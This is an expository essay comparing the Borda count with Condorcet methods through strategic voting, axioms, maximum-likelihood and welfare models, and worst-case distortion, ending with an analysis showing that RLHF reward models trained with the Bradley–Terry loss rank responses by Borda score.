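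Risse (2005), in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, concludes that neither side has an argument that should persuade the other. Risse takes Kemeny's rule as the proper form of majority rule. On this account, Borda measures the support for each option across the ballots, while Kemeny measures the support for each ranking across the head-to-head contests. Each maximises something worth having, so Risse considers both reasonable and neither uniquely so. Saari complains in *Which is better* that "reasonable" has little substance in this argument. But the cancellation argument seems to persuade only those who already accept consistency for winners, and Risse is right at least that a Condorcet supporter need not accept that consistency.

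### Copies of a losing option

The five-voter example can also be read as evidence against the Borda count. All five voters rank Z immediately below Y, so Z is a slightly worse clone of Y. Without Z, X would beat Y by 3 to 2. Y's supporters could therefore win the election by nominating a second candidate just like Y but a little less appealing. Clones harm a candidate under plurality voting because they split the first-place votes, but they can help under the Borda count because each one is another opponent for Y to beat on every ballot.

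A small faction can exploit this if it can nominate enough candidates. If a share q of voters prefers Y to X, and every voter ranks the clones directly below Y, then Y overtakes X once the number of clones exceeds 1/q − 2. A 40% minority needs one clone, and a 10% minority needs nine. If X is the Condorcet winner, it remains so however many of these clones are added.

The tactic works only if X's supporters rank the original above the copy. If all three put Z above Y, X wins with 6 points to Z's 5 and Y's 4. X still wins if only two of them do. They may rank Z above Y even if they prefer Y.

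### Burying a rival

Burying means ranking a strong rival lower than one honestly would. It is the oldest practical complaint against the Borda count and helped end the method's use at the Institut de France. Borda reportedly answered that his scheme was "intended for only honest men".

Condorcet's example with 81 voters shows how much strategic voting can distort a Borda count. If everyone votes honestly, B wins by 109 points to A's 101. If nine of the 30 voters who rank A, B, C move B to last place, B drops to 100 and A wins. The 29 voters who rank B, A, C can retaliate by moving A to last place. If everyone in both groups does this, C wins with 92 points to B's 79 and A's 72, even though 59 of the 81 voters honestly rank C last.

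Condorcet methods would also elect C on those final ballots, since C beats A by 50 to 31 and B by 42 to 39. But they make burying less tempting on this profile. Minimax elects A if everyone is honest, and to change that, B's supporters need to create a majority cycle, which takes 21 of the 29 voters. Under the Borda count, nine of A's supporters are enough to change the result. One profile can't establish a general rate, but it shows how the difference arises. Under Borda every buried ballot takes a point from the rival, whereas under a Condorcet method burying has no effect until it reverses a majority or changes margins that the fallback rule uses.

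### Maskin's weaker independence condition

The Borda count violates Arrow's independence condition, which requires the collective order of two options to depend only on how voters rank those two. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that the condition is stricter than its purpose requires. It is usually justified as a way to prevent spoilers, but it also stops a rule from taking any account of how strongly voters feel.

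Maskin's modified condition requires the collective order of x and y to be the same in two profiles if every voter ranks x and y the same way in both, with the same number of options between them. The Borda count meets this condition because the number of options between x and y determines how many more points a ballot gives to one than to the other. In the five-voter example, the Borda count violates Arrow's condition when the two voters switch from Y, Z, X to Y, X, Z. This does not violate Maskin's condition, because Z is no longer between Y and X.

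The case for counting the options in between rests on probability. Suppose an observer knows nothing in advance that distinguishes three options, X, Y and Z, so that any assignment of a voter's high, middle and low values to them is equally likely. If the voter ranks Z between X and Y, the gap between X and Y is the whole distance from the high value to the low one. If the voter ranks Z above or below both, the gap is only part of that distance. An option in between is therefore evidence of a stronger preference. Maskin shows that this is the only such inference the observer can draw from rankings alone. The Borda points also imply that the gap is twice as large when Z is in between, which this argument does not establish.

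The exact points come from a theorem. Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only continuous rule for rankings that

- gives an answer for every profile,
- treats all voters alike and all options alike,
- responds positively to added support,
- meets the modified independence condition, and
- satisfies a weak form of consistency.

The weak form of consistency requires only that when separate groups produce the same strict ranking, the top option stays on top when the groups are combined. Maskin adopts it because Young's own condition is "very strong". Nearly every standard method satisfies the weak form, and almost as many satisfy each of the other requirements except modified independence, so modified independence distinguishes Borda. The proof assumes a continuum of voters. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves a version for finite electorates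 with more than three candidates. This version replaces continuity and the consistency condition with the requirement that the collective ranking preserve any unanimous preference between two options.

Whether the modified condition prevents spoilers depends on how "spoiler" is defined. For Maskin, a spoiler is an option that changes the order of two others when some voters move it from the bottom of their ballots to the top. Z is not a spoiler in this sense in the five-voter example, because voters only move it to a position between Y and X. It is a spoiler by Holliday and Pacuit's definition.

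Clones also undermine the argument about strength of feeling. An observer who knows that Z is nearly identical to Y can no longer treat the three options as interchangeable in advance, and Z's place between Y and X is then almost no evidence of the size of the gap between Y and X. The inference is most plausible when nobody with a stake in the result chooses the list of options. Maskin stresses that strength of preference is central to welfare economics even if one thinks it has no place in elections. For elections, he has argued for Condorcet voting, as a co-author in the Democracy Reform Primer Series.

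### Rules that combine the two

Black's procedure chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. Young and Levenglick called it "somewhat ad hoc" because it starts from two existing rules rather than from properties that a good rule should have. Barberà and Bossert answer this criticism with what they believe is the first set of axioms for Black's procedure. They start with pairs of options that are adjacent, or nearly so, on every ballot, where the two principles are easiest to reconcile, and extend the comparison from there.

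Other methods use Borda scores to eliminate options rather than to pick the winner. Baldwin's rule removes the option with the lowest Borda score, recalculates the scores among those that remain, and repeats. In each round, Nanson's rule removes every option whose score is at or below the average. The table gives the winners for the five voters, Condorcet's 81 voters and the majority cycle in his 60-voter example.

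| | 5 voters | 81 voters | 60 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | Y | B | B |
| Black | X | A | B |
| Baldwin | X | A | A |
| Nanson | X | A | B |

In the first two profiles, both elimination rules discard the weak third option and decide between the other two by majority vote. They give different results for the 60 voters, where B has 69 points, A 58 and C 53. Nanson removes both A and C because they score below the average of 60, which leaves B. Baldwin removes only C, the lowest scorer, and A then beats B by 33 to 27.

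Goto and Nakada study the whole family, which they call recursive Borda rules. Each rule removes options in rounds, based only on the current scores, and every round removes at least the lowest-scoring options unless all scores are equal. They prove that such a rule is Condorcet-consistent exactly when it never removes an option with an above-average score. A Condorcet winner always scores above average and remains the Condorcet winner as other options are removed, so a rule that meets this condition never removes it. To prove the converse, they take any option with an above-average score and construct a second profile with the same scores, up to a common multiple, in which that option is the Condorcet winner. Because the rule depends only on scores, if it removes the option in the first profile, it removes a Condorcet winner in the second. Among the Condorcet-consistent rules in the family,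 Baldwin's therefore removes the fewest options per round and Nanson's the most.

Goto and Nakada cite John Smith's 1973 result that, among elimination procedures based on scoring rules, only those using Borda scores always elect the Condorcet winner when one exists. Instant runoff instead eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, which is why it eliminated the Condorcet winner in Burlington and Alaska.

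These rules give up full consistency in exchange. In the nine-voter example above, Baldwin and Nanson both produce a three-way tie for the first six voters and choose A for the other three, but they choose C for all nine. The balanced cycle doesn't affect the Borda differences while B is present, but once B is eliminated, the cycle's majority for C over A counts. Goto and Nakada require consistency only within each elimination round. If two electorates would both remove an option in the current round, their union must remove it too. Together with neutrality, cancellation, a weaker form of faithfulness and the requirement to start afresh with the remaining options, this condition leads back to elimination by Borda scores. Every rule that satisfies all these conditions is Condorcet-consistent.

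According to earlier studies that Goto and Nakada review, it is NP-hard to work out how to manipulate Baldwin's or Nanson's rule, and both are less open to manipulation than points systems when there are three options. The University of Melbourne and the city of Marquette, Michigan, have used rules of this type in real elections. Marquette repealed its ordinance in 1933 because the counting was too complicated.

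## Can truth or welfare settle which rule is right?

Defenders of the Borda count appeal to consistency, defenders of the Condorcet winner appeal to majority rule, and neither side has to accept the other's premise. A standard outside the votes might decide between them. If one option is in fact the best, a good rule should find it as often as possible. Where voters want different things, a good rule should perhaps maximize their total welfare.

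Condorcet treated voting as a way to pool information to find the correct answer, as Young (1995) explains in *Optimal Voting Rules*. On this view, voters disagree only because they make errors of judgment. Modern theorists, following Arrow, have mostly treated voting as a way to combine different preferences and values, in which case no voter is mistaken.

### Votes as evidence about a correct ranking

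In Condorcet's model, the options have a true order of quality. Each voter compares every pair independently and orders it correctly with probability p, where ½ < p < 1. A voter whose answers form a cycle starts again. The resulting rankings follow the Mallows model with φ = (1 − p)/p.

Let q = p/(1 − p), the odds that a voter orders a pair correctly. If a given ranking is the true one, the probability of the observed profile is proportional to q raised to the number of pairwise judgments that agree with it. The most likely true ranking is therefore the Kemeny ranking, whatever the value of p.

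Several rankings put the same option first, so finding the option most likely to be best also requires adding up their probabilities. The five-voter example contains 15 pairwise judgments, and the number that agree with each ranking is in brackets.

| Best option | Rankings that put it first | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| X | X, Y, Z (11) and X, Z, Y (6) | q^11 + q^6 |
| Y | Y, X, Z (10) and Y, Z, X (9) | q^10 + q^9 |
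| Z | Z, X, Y (5) and Z, Y, X (4) | q^5 + q^4 |

If all six rankings were equally likely before the vote, an option's chance of being best is its weight divided by the sum of the three weights. X and Y are equally likely to be best when q³ = q² + 1, which gives q ≈ 1.466 and p ≈ 0.594. Y is more likely to be best than X when p is lower than this, and less likely when p is higher.

| p | X is best | Y is best | Z is best |
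|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 40.2% | 43.8% | 16.0% |
| 0.60 | 47.4% | 46.5% | 6.1% |
| 0.70 | 62.0% | 37.4% | 0.5% |
| 0.80 | 76.2% | 23.8% | 0.0% |

Condorcet argued that an option which beats all the others is most likely to be best. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, pointed out that this is not strictly true and that Borda's rule sometimes gives the better estimate.

When voters do little better than guess, q is 1 + ε for some small ε, and q^k is about 1 + kε, so an option's weight depends on the total number of agreements over all the rankings that put it first. The total is 11 + 6 = 17 for X, 10 + 9 = 19 for Y and 5 + 4 = 9 for Z. Each total is twice the option's Borda score plus 5, because the contest between the other two options always contributes 5 votes. When voters are accurate, the highest power of q outweighs everything else, and the option most likely to be best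 is the one at the top of the Kemeny ranking, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

Procaccia, Reddi and Shah proved both limits for any fixed number of voters and options in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012). In *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, Elkind and Shah say that Young's analysis of the best option appears to be flawed, because his calculations allowed the true order to contain cycles. Young's version still leads to Borda when voters are inaccurate, but when they are accurate it picks the option with the smallest total margin of defeat, which is again the Condorcet winner if one exists. With three options, the versions with and without cycles give identical weights, because the two options below the best one cannot form a cycle, so the figure of 0.594 is the same in both.

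The same model can recommend X or Y for the same votes, depending on whether the group wants a full ranking or only the best option. At p = 0.55, the most likely full ranking is X, Y, Z, which the Kemeny rule selects, but the option most likely to be best is Y. Procaccia and colleagues found that when voters are inaccurate, the best rule for identifying the top k options in order is the Borda count for k = 1 and the Kemeny rule when k is the number of options, with a sequence of rules in between.

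The range in which Borda gives the better answer also shrinks as the electorate grows. Elkind and Shah show that if every ballot is copied k times, the crossing point moves from q to the k-th root of q. With 30 voters ranking X, Y, Z and 20 ranking Y, Z, X, it falls from 0.594 to about 0.510, and with 300 and 200 to about 0.501. But a large electorate divided like this would be evidence against the model. If X or Y is truly best, the ranking Y, X, Z should be more common under the model than at least one of the two rankings cast, yet no voter chose it.

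### Which rules estimate a truth?

A maximum-likelihood estimator picks the answer that would make the observed votes most probable. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, asked which familiar rules are such estimators for at least one model of voters' errors. They required the votes to be drawn independently from the same distribution, given the correct answer. Without independence, every rule would qualify, because a model could assign zero probability to every profile on which the rule gives the wrong answer.

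Every scoring rule passes this test. For the Borda count, Conitzer and Sandholm make the probability of a ballot proportional to 2 raised to the number of points it gives the best option. With three options, a voter then puts the best option first with probability 4/7, second with probability 2/7 and last with probability 1/7. The five voters give X 6 points, Y 7 and Z 2, so the weights are 2⁶ = 64 for X, 2⁷ = 128 for Y and 2² = 4 for Z. Y is therefore twice as likely as X to be best, and it stays ahead if 2 is replaced by any other number above 1. In this model, unlike in Condorcet's, the Borda winner is the option most likely to be best however accurate the voters are.

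This result is weak support for Borda, because the same construction with different points also works for plurality. The question is then whether the error model is realistic. There is reason to prefer Condorcet's model if voters judge options in pairs, and the Borda model if they place the best option roughly near the top.

The Copeland rule, minimax and ranked pairs fail as estimators of the best option and also as estimators of the true ranking. When votes are independent given the right answer, the evidence from two sets of votes adds up, so an estimator of this kind that picks the same answer from each set must also pick it from the combined set. This property is called consistency, and no Condorcet-consistent rule for choosing winners has it. Condorcet's own model avoids this problem because its votes are independent given the whole true ranking but not given only the best option. Even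 if we know that X is best, the first few ballots are evidence about whether Y is better than Z, and so about how later ballots will rank them.

Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, think it is too strict to require a maximum-likelihood estimator, since only one rule can meet that standard for each error model. They ask how many votes a rule needs to recover the true ranking with high probability. One family of rules returns the majority ranking whenever the pairwise majorities form a consistent ranking. This family includes Kemeny and Copeland, although Copeland is not a maximum-likelihood estimator in Conitzer and Sandholm's sense. In Condorcet's model, the number of votes these rules need grows logarithmically with the number of options, and no rule can improve on that by more than a constant factor, while the number plurality needs grows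 exponentially.

Caragiannis and colleagues define another family of rules by the positions of options in the votes. If A appears among the top k places more often than B does for every k, a rule in this family must rank A above B. The Borda count qualifies because an option's Borda score is the number of times it appears in the top place, plus the number of times in the top two, and so on down to the second-last place. Rules in both families become certain to find the true ranking as the number of votes grows without limit. This holds for Condorcet's model and for any other in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs it gets wrong. With enough votes of this sort, the choice between Borda and Condorcet makes no difference, so accuracy can favor one over the other only when votes are few or their errors follow a different pattern.

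Few and unreliable votes do occur in practice, however. Procaccia and colleagues started from EteRNA, an online game whose players design RNA molecules and vote on which designs a laboratory should make. The laboratory can make only a few each week, and whether a design folds into a stable shape is a matter of fact. In their experiments, the methods that are optimal for very inaccurate voters, including the Borda count for complete rankings, also outperformed the alternatives at practical error levels. This is the best evidence for using Borda to find a correct answer, though it comes from votes that follow the assumed models.

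The idea of a true ranking suits political elections less well. Darlington observes that Borda and Kemeny were developed for models in which candidates differ only in excellence, not for spatial models. Darlington cites a study by Tideman and Plassmann of hundreds of real elections, in which spatial models fitted the data far better. If most of the disagreement is about policy, there may be no true ranking to estimate.

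### The same rankings, different welfare

Suppose the aim is to maximise the sum of the voters' utilities, which measure how much each voter values each option. Suppose also that the two voters who rank Y, Z, X value Y at 1, Z at 0.5 and X at 0, and that the three who rank X, Y, Z value X at 1 and Z at 0. The ballots of these three voters show only that they value Y somewhere between 0 and 1.

| Value of Y to each of the three | Total for X | Total for Y | Total for Z |
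|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

Each of the five ballots is the same in both rows, so no rule based only on rankings can choose the better option in both. The totals are equal when the three voters value Y at one third. The Borda count in effect assumes a value of one half, which puts Y ahead by 3.5 to 3.0.

Majority voting rests on a different assumption, that for every pair of options, the differences in voters' utilities are spread symmetrically around their average. X beats Y in a head-to-head vote if the median difference (utility for X minus utility for Y) is positive, while X gives more total welfare if the mean difference is positive. Under symmetry, the median and the mean coincide, so the Condorcet winner is also the best option for total welfare. Symmetry fails when a small majority with mild preferences faces a minority with strong ones.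 For example, when the three value Y at 0.9, the differences are 0.1 for each of them and −1 for each of the other two, so the median is 0.1 but the mean is −0.34.

The search for truth and the search for welfare are closely related. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) restates a theorem that a voting rule maximises total utility under some assignment of utilities to ballots exactly when it is a maximum-likelihood estimator for some error model. The two are linked because the probabilities of independent votes multiply, so their logarithms add up across voters just as utilities do. The Borda count maximises total utility if each voter's utilities fall by equal steps from one rank to the next. But no fixed way of converting ballots into utilities can make a Condorcet-consistent rule do so. A supporter of Condorcet can answer that real utilities are not a fixed function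 of the ballot, as the two rows of the table illustrate.

### Average welfare in simulated elections

Nobody can observe utilities in a real election, so researchers generate them from a model, derive the ballots and see which option a rule picks. The usual score is social utility efficiency, also called voter satisfaction efficiency:

(average welfare from the rule's choice − average welfare from a random choice) ÷ (average welfare from the best choice − average welfare from a random choice).

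On this measure, a rule that always finds the best option scores 100%, and picking at random scores 0%. The measure gives nearly full credit for choosing an option almost as good as the best, unlike a count of how often the rule finds the best one.

Robert Weber, who introduced the measure in 1977, studied the case in which every voter's value for every option is an independent random number. If those numbers are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and there are many voters, the efficiency with m options is √(m/(m + 1)) for the Borda count and √(3m)/(m + 1) for plurality.

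| Options | Borda | Plurality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| 3 | 86.6% | 75.0% |
| 5 | 91.3% | 64.5% |
| 10 | 95.3% | 49.8% |

With two options, Borda and plurality are both simple majority voting, which loses some welfare because it ignores how much each voter cares. Adding options helps Borda because an option's place in a longer ranking is a finer measure of its value to the voter, but plurality still counts only first choices.

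The model suits Borda especially well because the average values of the first, second and third choices among three options are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, which are equally spaced, like Borda scores. Merrill's later simulations also favored Borda, with a slightly higher efficiency than Black's procedure. The two rules differ only when the Condorcet winner is not the Borda winner, so choosing the Condorcet winner in those cases lowered welfare slightly on average.

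Spatial models can favour Condorcet. Suppose many voters are spread evenly in all directions around a centre, with fewer further out, and each voter loses utility in proportion to their distance from the winner. The option nearest the centre then beats every other by a majority and also has the smallest average distance from the voters. Any Condorcet-consistent rule elects this option, but the Borda count may not, because Borda scores also depend on where the losing options are.

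*Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2015) guarded against this dependence by testing 54 rules on six sources of three-candidate elections: two opinion surveys, two spatial models and two standard random models. It measured how often each rule elected the candidate with the highest total utility when everyone voted sincerely. Most rules had very similar scores, but a few, such as plurality and choosing one ballot at random, did poorly. In Holliday and Pacuit's (2025) spatial simulations of 36 methods, Condorcet methods and Borda gave the highest expected welfare, well ahead of instant runoff and plurality. Simulated welfare is therefore good evidence against plurality, but it gives little reason to prefer either Borda or Condorcet to the other.

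These scores assume honest ballots, which Green-Armytage and colleagues warn is less plausible for rules that often reward insincerity. They separately measured how often no group of voters could gain by changing its ballots. The most resistant rules, apart from letting one voter decide, were the Hare rule and Condorcet-Hare, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Hare winner otherwise. Borda is open to burying, which they expect to reduce welfare. In Darlington's simulations, Condorcet-Hare also resisted strategy much better than minimax, but minimax picked better winners.

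Burying doesn't always reduce welfare, though. If two of the three voters who prefer X move Y to last place, X wins the Borda count. Total utility falls from 4.7 to 3.0 if all three value Y at 0.9, but rises from 2.3 to 3.0 if they value Y at 0.1. Voters gain more from burying Y when they value it at 0.1, which is also when burying raises the total. A simulation of strategic voting therefore needs a model of utilities and assumptions about who votes strategically and what they know about the other ballots.

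### The worst case

Average scores depend on which elections are common, but researchers can avoid that dependence by looking for the worst election instead. Distortion is the largest possible ratio between the best achievable welfare and the welfare that a rule delivers, over all utilities that fit the ballots. Without a limit on utilities, this ratio has no upper bound, because one voter might care a million times more than the rest. A common restriction is to place voters and options in a space where each voter prefers nearer options, and to measure the harm from a choice by its total distance from the voters. Distortion is then the largest possible ratio of the chosen option's total distance to the smallest total available.

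A short argument gives the main bounds. Suppose a rule picks W although B is the best option. Let D be the distance between W and B, n the number of voters, and s the share of voters who prefer W to B.

- Each voter who prefers W is at least D/2 from B, so B's total distance is at least nsD/2.
- Choosing W instead of B adds nothing to the distance for those voters and at most D for each of the others, so W's total is greater by at most n(1 − s)D.

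The ratio is therefore at most 1 + 2(1 − s)/s, which equals 2/s − 1. A Condorcet winner has more than half the votes against any rival, so its ratio is always below 3. No deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio below 3, because when two options tie, half the voters may be located at the losing option and the other half midway between the two, which makes the winner's total distance three times the loser's. Anshelevich and colleagues proved a bound of 5 for the Copeland rule. In 2020, Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah proved that some deterministic rule keeps the ratio at or below 3 on every profile, including those with cycles.

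The guarantee for the Borda count gets worse with every added option. Suppose there are m options, W is the Borda winner and B is any rival. Each ballot that ranks W above B gives W at most m − 1 more points than B, and each ballot that ranks B above W gives B at least one more point than W. For W to score at least as high as B, at least 1/m of the voters must therefore rank W above B. This limits the Borda count's distortion to 2m − 1, which is 5 with three options and 19 with ten.

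The earlier ten-option example, in which Y wins the Borda count although 89 of 100 voters put X first, can come close to this bound. Suppose those 89 voters are exactly at X, the other 11 are halfway between X and Y, and the other eight options are almost at Y. If X and Y are one unit apart, the voters' total distance is 5.5 from X and 94.5 from Y, a ratio of about 17. In the five-voter example, the ratio can reach 4 if the group picks Y, but only 7/3 if it picks X.

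The Condorcet winner is much safer by this measure, but it covers only the worst cases. Borda's worst case combines a majority with intense preferences, a nearly indifferent minority and many options almost identical to Y. If the minority had the intense preferences instead, Y could be better than X.

Borda's guarantee changes again if ballots are partly random. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) analyses the Plackett–Luce model, in which a voter fills in a ranking from the top and picks each next option with a probability proportional to e^(β × utility). Choices follow utilities more closely when β is higher. In a large election, Borda's distortion is at most β(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β), about 2.2 for β = 1 and 5.1 for β = 5, and it doesn't grow with the number of options. The proof needs only that the Borda winner's expected score is at least the average and at least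 that of the best option. Randomness helps because a voter who barely prefers X to Y will often rank Y above X, so the vote shares partly reflect the strength of preferences.

### Networks trained for welfare

If researchers know how utilities are distributed, they can search for the best rule directly. *Learning to Elect* did this in 2021 by training neural networks on simulated elections with up to 99 voters and 29 options. The networks were given only the rankings and trained to predict which option had the highest total utility. Each voter's utilities summed to 1. Under the "uniform" distribution, every division of that total was equally likely. Under the "polarized" one, a voter usually had one strong favourite, and under the "indecisive" one, most voters valued the options about equally. The table gives the percentage of elections in which each method chose the option with the highest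 total utility.

| | Uniform | Polarized | Indecisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best network | 69 | 68 | 70 |
| Optimal scoring rule | 65 | 65 | 67 |
| Borda | 56 | 50 | 61 |
| Copeland | 52 | 48 | 56 |
| Minimax | 50 | 46 | 53 |
| Plurality | 42 | 47 | 39 |

The networks beat Borda by 9 to 18 percentage points, and Borda beat both Condorcet-consistent rules in every column. The optimal scoring rule achieves most of the networks' advantage over Borda. It gives each place a score equal to the average utility of the options that voters rank there, which maximises expected welfare in this setting. The networks' lead of 3 or 4 points over this rule does not mean that they deliver more welfare, because they, unlike the rule, were trained to name the best option as often as possible.

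The ranking of Borda above Copeland and minimax depends on the simulation's assumptions. If each voter's utilities are drawn independently from a distribution that treats all options alike, the resulting ballots follow impartial culture. Green-Armytage and colleagues make a similar point about a theorem by Apesteguia and colleagues that some scoring rule gives higher expected welfare than any other rule based on rankings. The theorem assumes that utilities are independent and identically distributed. Under that assumption, all candidates in a large plurality election would receive almost equal vote shares, which does not happen in real elections.

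Even within this model, the best choice for the five voters depends on the distribution. With three options and the uniform distribution, a first choice is worth 11/18 on average, a second 5/18 and a third 2/18. X's expected total is (3 × 11 + 2 × 2)/18 and Y's is (2 × 11 + 3 × 5)/18, so they tie at 37/18. The polarized distribution makes second choices relatively less valuable and favours X, while the indecisive one makes them more valuable and favours Y.

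## Which voting rule does training on human feedback follow?

Developers who train chatbots on human feedback rarely name a voting rule, but their procedure has to settle disagreements when it combines people's judgments into a single score for each response. In the simplest case, it ranks responses by the Borda count. Fairly small changes in how developers collect or process the judgments can change the rule.

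### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts with a language model that can already answer prompts. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard three-step procedure.

1. Labellers read a prompt and two responses to it, and say which response they prefer.
2. Developers fit a reward model, usually a neural network, which gives each response a score r. Each comparison in which a labeller preferred a to b adds log(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))) to a total called the loss, and the developers look for the scores that make the loss smallest.
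3. Developers train the language model to produce responses with high scores, but with a penalty for moving away from its starting point.

The expression in the second step is close to 0 when a scores far above b, and large when a scores far below b. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the labeller's answer. The loss is therefore smallest for the scores that make the observed answers most probable.

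The third step trains the language model to maximise its average score minus 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far its response probabilities have moved from their starting values. If developers could set every probability freely, the best solution would multiply each response's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the response's score, and rescale the results to sum to 1. A larger β favours high-scoring responses more strongly.

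The Bradley–Terry model assumes that all labellers share one scale of quality and that disagreement is noise, so a 60–40 split means that two responses are almost equally good. But the same split could come from two groups with firm, opposing views. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the labeller is. They imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which seriously harms the few users who need them.

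### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda count

Let P(a, b) be the share of labellers who prefer a to b. Suppose that the data cover every pair of responses equally often and are plentiful enough to reveal these shares exactly. Suppose also that the reward model can give each response any score at all. Write σ(t) for 1/(1 + e^−t), so that the model's predicted share for a against b is σ(r(a) − r(b)). The loss is then

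L(r) = −Σ P(a, b) log σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses. The theorem is that if some finite scores minimise L, they rank the responses in order of their Borda scores.

The proof has two steps. At the minimum, a small change in any one score leaves the loss unchanged to first order. Setting the derivative with respect to r(a) to zero gives

Σ P(a, b) = Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)),

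with both sums over all b other than a. The left side is a's Borda score divided by the number of labellers, and the right side is the total that the fitted model predicts. The fit can get individual contests wrong, but it must get every response's total right.

If r(a) > r(c), the model predicts a larger share for a than for c against any third response, because σ is increasing. Between a and c, it predicts more than half for a. So a has the larger predicted total, and therefore the larger Borda score. If r(a) = r(c), the same comparison shows that their Borda scores are equal.

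If a response wins every vote against every rival, raising its score always reduces the loss, so no finite score minimises it. Developers can prevent this by adding to the loss a term (λ/2)Σr(a)² that penalises large scores. This adds λr(a) to the right side of the equation, which still increases with r(a), so the responses are ranked by Borda score as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the theorem with this penalty included.

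Halpern and colleagues trace the equation that sets actual totals equal to predicted totals to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Ford in 1957, and Daniels (1969) and Jech (1983) restated it. All of them assumed that the Bradley–Terry model held, which makes the Borda and Condorcet winners coincide. Anderson and colleagues came closest to the present theorem in 2009, in a paper on Borda voting and Zermelo's ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues then applied the result to RLHF, where the assumption often fails because labellers want different things.

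### The five voters as labellers

In the five-voter example, the fitted scores put Y about 0.305 above X and 1.546 above Z.

| | Share of the votes | Share predicted by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| X preferred to Y | 60% | 42% |
| X preferred to Z | 60% | 78% |
| Y preferred to Z | 100% | 82% |

None of the three predictions is correct, and the first gets the majority wrong, but each option's predicted total matches its total from the votes. X, for example, gets 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 from the votes and 0.42 + 0.78 = 1.2 from the model. The model has to fit three vote shares with only two gaps between scores. It must put Y well above Z to account for Y's unanimous win, and X's modest win over Z then leaves X below Y. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same profile, with colours as the options, and calls the preference for the Borda winner counterintuitive.

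How often the trained language model produces Y also depends on β and on the starting model. If the starting model gives all three responses equal probability and β is 1, the ideal third step gives Y a probability of 51%, X 38% and Z 11%. If β is 10 instead, Y gets 95% and X 5%, so harder optimisation turns a small gap in scores into a near-certain choice. If the starting model gives X 60%, Y 30% and Z 10%, then at β = 1 the trained model still produces X most often, with a probability of 58% compared with 39% for Y. The Borda order determines which responses gain most relative to their original probability, but not which response is most common after training.

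Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data in which the options were the numbers from 0 to 1. An option a below 0.8 was worth a to every labeller, while one at 0.8 or above was worth 2a to half the labellers and nothing to the other half. The average value of every option is therefore a. Its Borda score is different, because that score depends on which options each labeller prefers and not on how strongly. At a = 0.8 the Borda score is 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as at a = 0.35. Their reward model's scores followed the Borda count closely and departed from the average value.

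They also trained reward models on real conversations labelled for two criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness, without telling the model which criterion applied. Because the type of prompt would have revealed the criterion, they had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data under the opposite one. They then tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The reward model trained on both criteria preferred the harmful response in 25% of the pairs, compared with 52% for one trained only on helpfulness and 4% for one trained only on harmlessness. This confirms that training on both criteria produces a compromise between them, but it does not test whether the compromise matches the Borda count.

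### Majority labels

Developers can change the voting rule without changing the loss function. Suppose they ask several labellers about each pair and keep only the majority's answer. For the five voters, X now beats both Y and Z, and Y beats Z, each with a share of 100%. The theorem still applies, but a response's total in this new table is the number of contests it wins. The reward model therefore follows the Copeland rule and ranks X first.

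Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, call this method Copeland RLHF. In practice it needs the penalty on large scores, because a Condorcet winner never loses in the new data, so its score would otherwise grow without limit. It also needs several labels per pair, which costs more. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers reduce their data to majority labels and treat the minority's votes as noise.

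Xiao and colleagues describe a different practice, in which only one person labels each pair. The share of people who prefer a given response in a pair is then always 0 or 1, so the Borda and Copeland totals are identical, and a response that wins all its comparisons gets the highest score. They call this agreement with Condorcet's principle "largely incidental", because it results from saving money on labels.

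The guarantee covers only the labels that developers collect, which may not match what a majority of the population wants. Suppose we pick one of the five voters independently at random to label each pair. Y is certain to beat Z. X wins both its contests with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, and Y wins both of its contests with probability 40%. In the remaining 24% of cases, the three labels form a cycle. Y, the Borda winner, therefore comes first more often than X, the Condorcet winner, even though the fit is Condorcet-consistent on every set of labels. If a reward model learns from many similar prompts, each labelled by a different person, its scores would also tend to reflect the average of those labels, and therefore the original vote shares.

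*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes methods that train a reward model as similar to finding Copeland winners. This seems to contradict the theorem, but every contest in the paper's example is either unanimous or an exact tie. In such cases, adding up votes gives the same totals as counting wins, if a tie counts as half a win.

Researchers can also change the loss itself. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) treats every loss function as an implicit voting rule, and *Differential Voting* (2026) tests this idea. In its experiments, the Bradley–Terry loss failed to recover Copeland winners when the preferences contained cycles or near-ties. A "soft Copeland" loss, which replaces the Copeland rule's sharp step at 50% with a steep curve, recovered them whenever the majorities were stable. Like the Copeland rule,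 it was sensitive to small changes near a tie.

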